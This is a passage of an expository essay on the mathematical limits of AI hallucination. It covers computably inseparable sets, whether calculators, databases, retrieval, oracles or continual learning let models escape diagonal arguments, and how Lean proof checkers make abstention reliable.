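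Suppose a program can list each of two sets, *A* and *B*, and the correct answer is yes for every member of *A* and no for every member of *B*. The theorem states that if *A* and *B* are computably inseparable, no computable system that always responds can answer every question about their members without giving a false answer, even if it may abstain on everything outside the two sets. If a system could do this, the inputs it answers yes to would form a set containing all of *A* and none of *B*. A program could then decide membership in that set by running the system, which contradicts the assumption that *A* and *B* are computably inseparable.

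For example, let *A* be the set of programs that print "yes" and stop, and *B* the set of programs that print "no" and stop. For any system, the self-referential program *P* from the discussion of real questions prints "no" if the system predicts that *P* will print "yes", and prints "yes" otherwise, so either prediction is false. If the system abstains, it avoids a false answer, but *P* then prints "yes", so the system has failed to answer a question about a member of *A*.

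A system that never answers falsely must therefore abstain on *P*, even though anyone can run *P* and see which answer it prints. A developer can run *P* and store the result in a table, but the improved system then abstains on another program. This happens again after every such improvement.

More computation also helps. A system can run each program for up to a million steps, report what it prints, and abstain if the program has not finished. This system is never wrong, and raising the limit to a billion steps lets it answer more questions without introducing errors. Without any limit it would answer every question about *A* and *B*, but on a program that runs forever it would never reply, which the paper treats as different from abstaining.

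In the paper's example, *A* is the set of statements that the axioms of a formal theory of arithmetic prove, and *B* is the set they refute. No system can answer correctly for every statement in *A* and *B*, even if it may abstain on all statements the axioms leave open. This limit does not apply to Presburger arithmetic, because an algorithm can decide every statement, though the time required still grows enormously.

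In this theorem, unlike in Theorem 3, the truth is fixed before anyone builds the system, and nobody designed it to defeat a particular model. But the theorem requires infinitely many questions. It does not show that a model must abstain on any finite set of questions about birthdays or court cases, and the paper does not estimate how often real systems hallucinate.

### What an outside source must add

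A model can also consult outside sources. Xu and colleagues write that Theorem 3 is "inapplicable" to models that use outside knowledge. This exemption is too broad, because a model with a calculator is still a single computable function, just as an ensemble is.

Even a source with real information about the truth may not prevent hallucination. Suppose a model can consult a database of correct answers to the first million questions on the list. One can choose those answers in any way, fill in the database, run the model on the next question, and define the correct answer to that question as something other than the model's output. The database contains no errors, but it helps the model only as much as a million training samples would, and Theorem 3 holds for any finite number of samples.

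Being able to look up the correct answer to every question except the one asked would not free a model from the limit. A model that always stops makes only finitely many lookups, so the construction can fix the answers to those first and then choose a correct answer to the original question that contradicts the model's output. If the truth can be arbitrary, an outside source therefore exempts the model only if it can answer the question asked. Real facts are less arbitrary, so a document about a related matter often helps.

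| Source | Information it adds about the truth | Where the diagonal argument can still force an error |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator | none beyond the rules of arithmetic | on some truth, as for a model alone |
| Database | the entries that people have put into it | on a question outside the database |
| Proof checker | none beyond the axioms and rules of logic | on some truth, as for a model alone |
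| Human expert | whatever the expert knows or can find out | on a question the expert cannot answer |

The table concerns all possible truths, and a tool can be very useful without adding information about them. A calculator, for example, prevents arithmetic slips. A database is most useful for arbitrary facts. Kalai and colleagues note that a neural network is less reliable than a database of publication titles, even if both draw on the same text. If a program had checked each case in the lawyer's brief against a complete legal database, it would have found that more than six did not exist, but it would not have established whether the genuine cases supported the lawyer's argument.

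Search engines extend this to facts that are newer than the training data, but Kalai and colleagues warn that if a search finds nothing, a test that gives no credit for abstaining still rewards a guess. Search may also not help with questions that require a calculation. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before it answers, correctly counted one.

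Unlike the other sources in the table, an expert can get a new observation, for instance by phoning the person whose birthday is in question. But experts make mistakes and have limited time. Xu and colleagues call it an open problem whether outside knowledge can work at the scale of real tasks.

### The claim of an "absolute escape"

Shi and colleagues make the strongest claim for outside sources, presenting retrieval as an "absolute escape" from the limits they prove. Their probabilistic version of the diagonal argument, discussed earlier, shows only that the chance of error is at least some tiny amount. Their paper appeared in March 2026 in the proceedings of AAAI, a major AI conference. In the abstract, they describe their work as the first formal theory of why retrieval works.

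The Oracle Escape Theorem states that, for some set of correct answers, every ordinary model errs but a model with an oracle does not. The proof defines the correct answer to each question as whatever the oracle returns. The model with the oracle copies that output, so it is right by definition, even if the output is nonsense.

A model that consults an oracle for the halting problem can answer every halting question, which no ordinary model can do. But a retrieval system is not such an oracle, because it runs a search program over a finite collection of documents, some of which are wrong or out of date.

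Even a model with a real oracle does not escape the limits completely. If the model always stops, one can run it on each question, consulting the oracle whenever it does, and define the correct answer as something different from its output, which makes the model wrong. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* likewise proves its theorem for a series of increasingly strong oracles.

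Shi and colleagues also propose continual learning, in which a model absorbs new information by further training. They point out that this can use fewer resources than retrieval for facts that users often need. If one update uses as many resources as 1,000 lookups, it saves resources once the model has used the fact more than 1,000 times. In Xu and colleagues' setting, however, each update is another stage of training, and Theorem 3 covers every stage. They also assume that the model's capacity grows with each update, but the capacity of a network with a fixed number of parameters cannot grow indefinitely.

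One of the proven limits on hallucination counts declining to answer as a failure. It concerns a random text too long for a model to store, and its measure of hallucination is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct text. A model that always declines to recite the text assigns it a probability of zero, so its hallucination score is infinite, the same as that of a model that always invents a different text. The result shows that a model cannot reproduce everything, but not that it must make anything up.

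### Mathematics with a proof checker

A proof checker can make abstention reliable, although it adds no information about the world. The model searches for a proof, and the system outputs a theorem only if the checker accepts the proof. Otherwise it outputs "I don't know". If the checker works correctly, every theorem the system outputs follows from the axioms, however often the model makes mistakes. A larger model or a longer search can then find more proofs without adding invalid ones. The inseparability theorem implies that such a system, if it always stops, must still abstain on some statements that the axioms of arithmetic prove or refute.

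Suppose a company publishes hundreds of mathematical manuscripts written by a model, and only some include proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. The results without Lean proofs could contain errors that nobody has noticed.

Readers no longer have to check each step of the results that have Lean proofs, but they still have to check that the Lean statement means the same as the theorem in the manuscript, because a checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.
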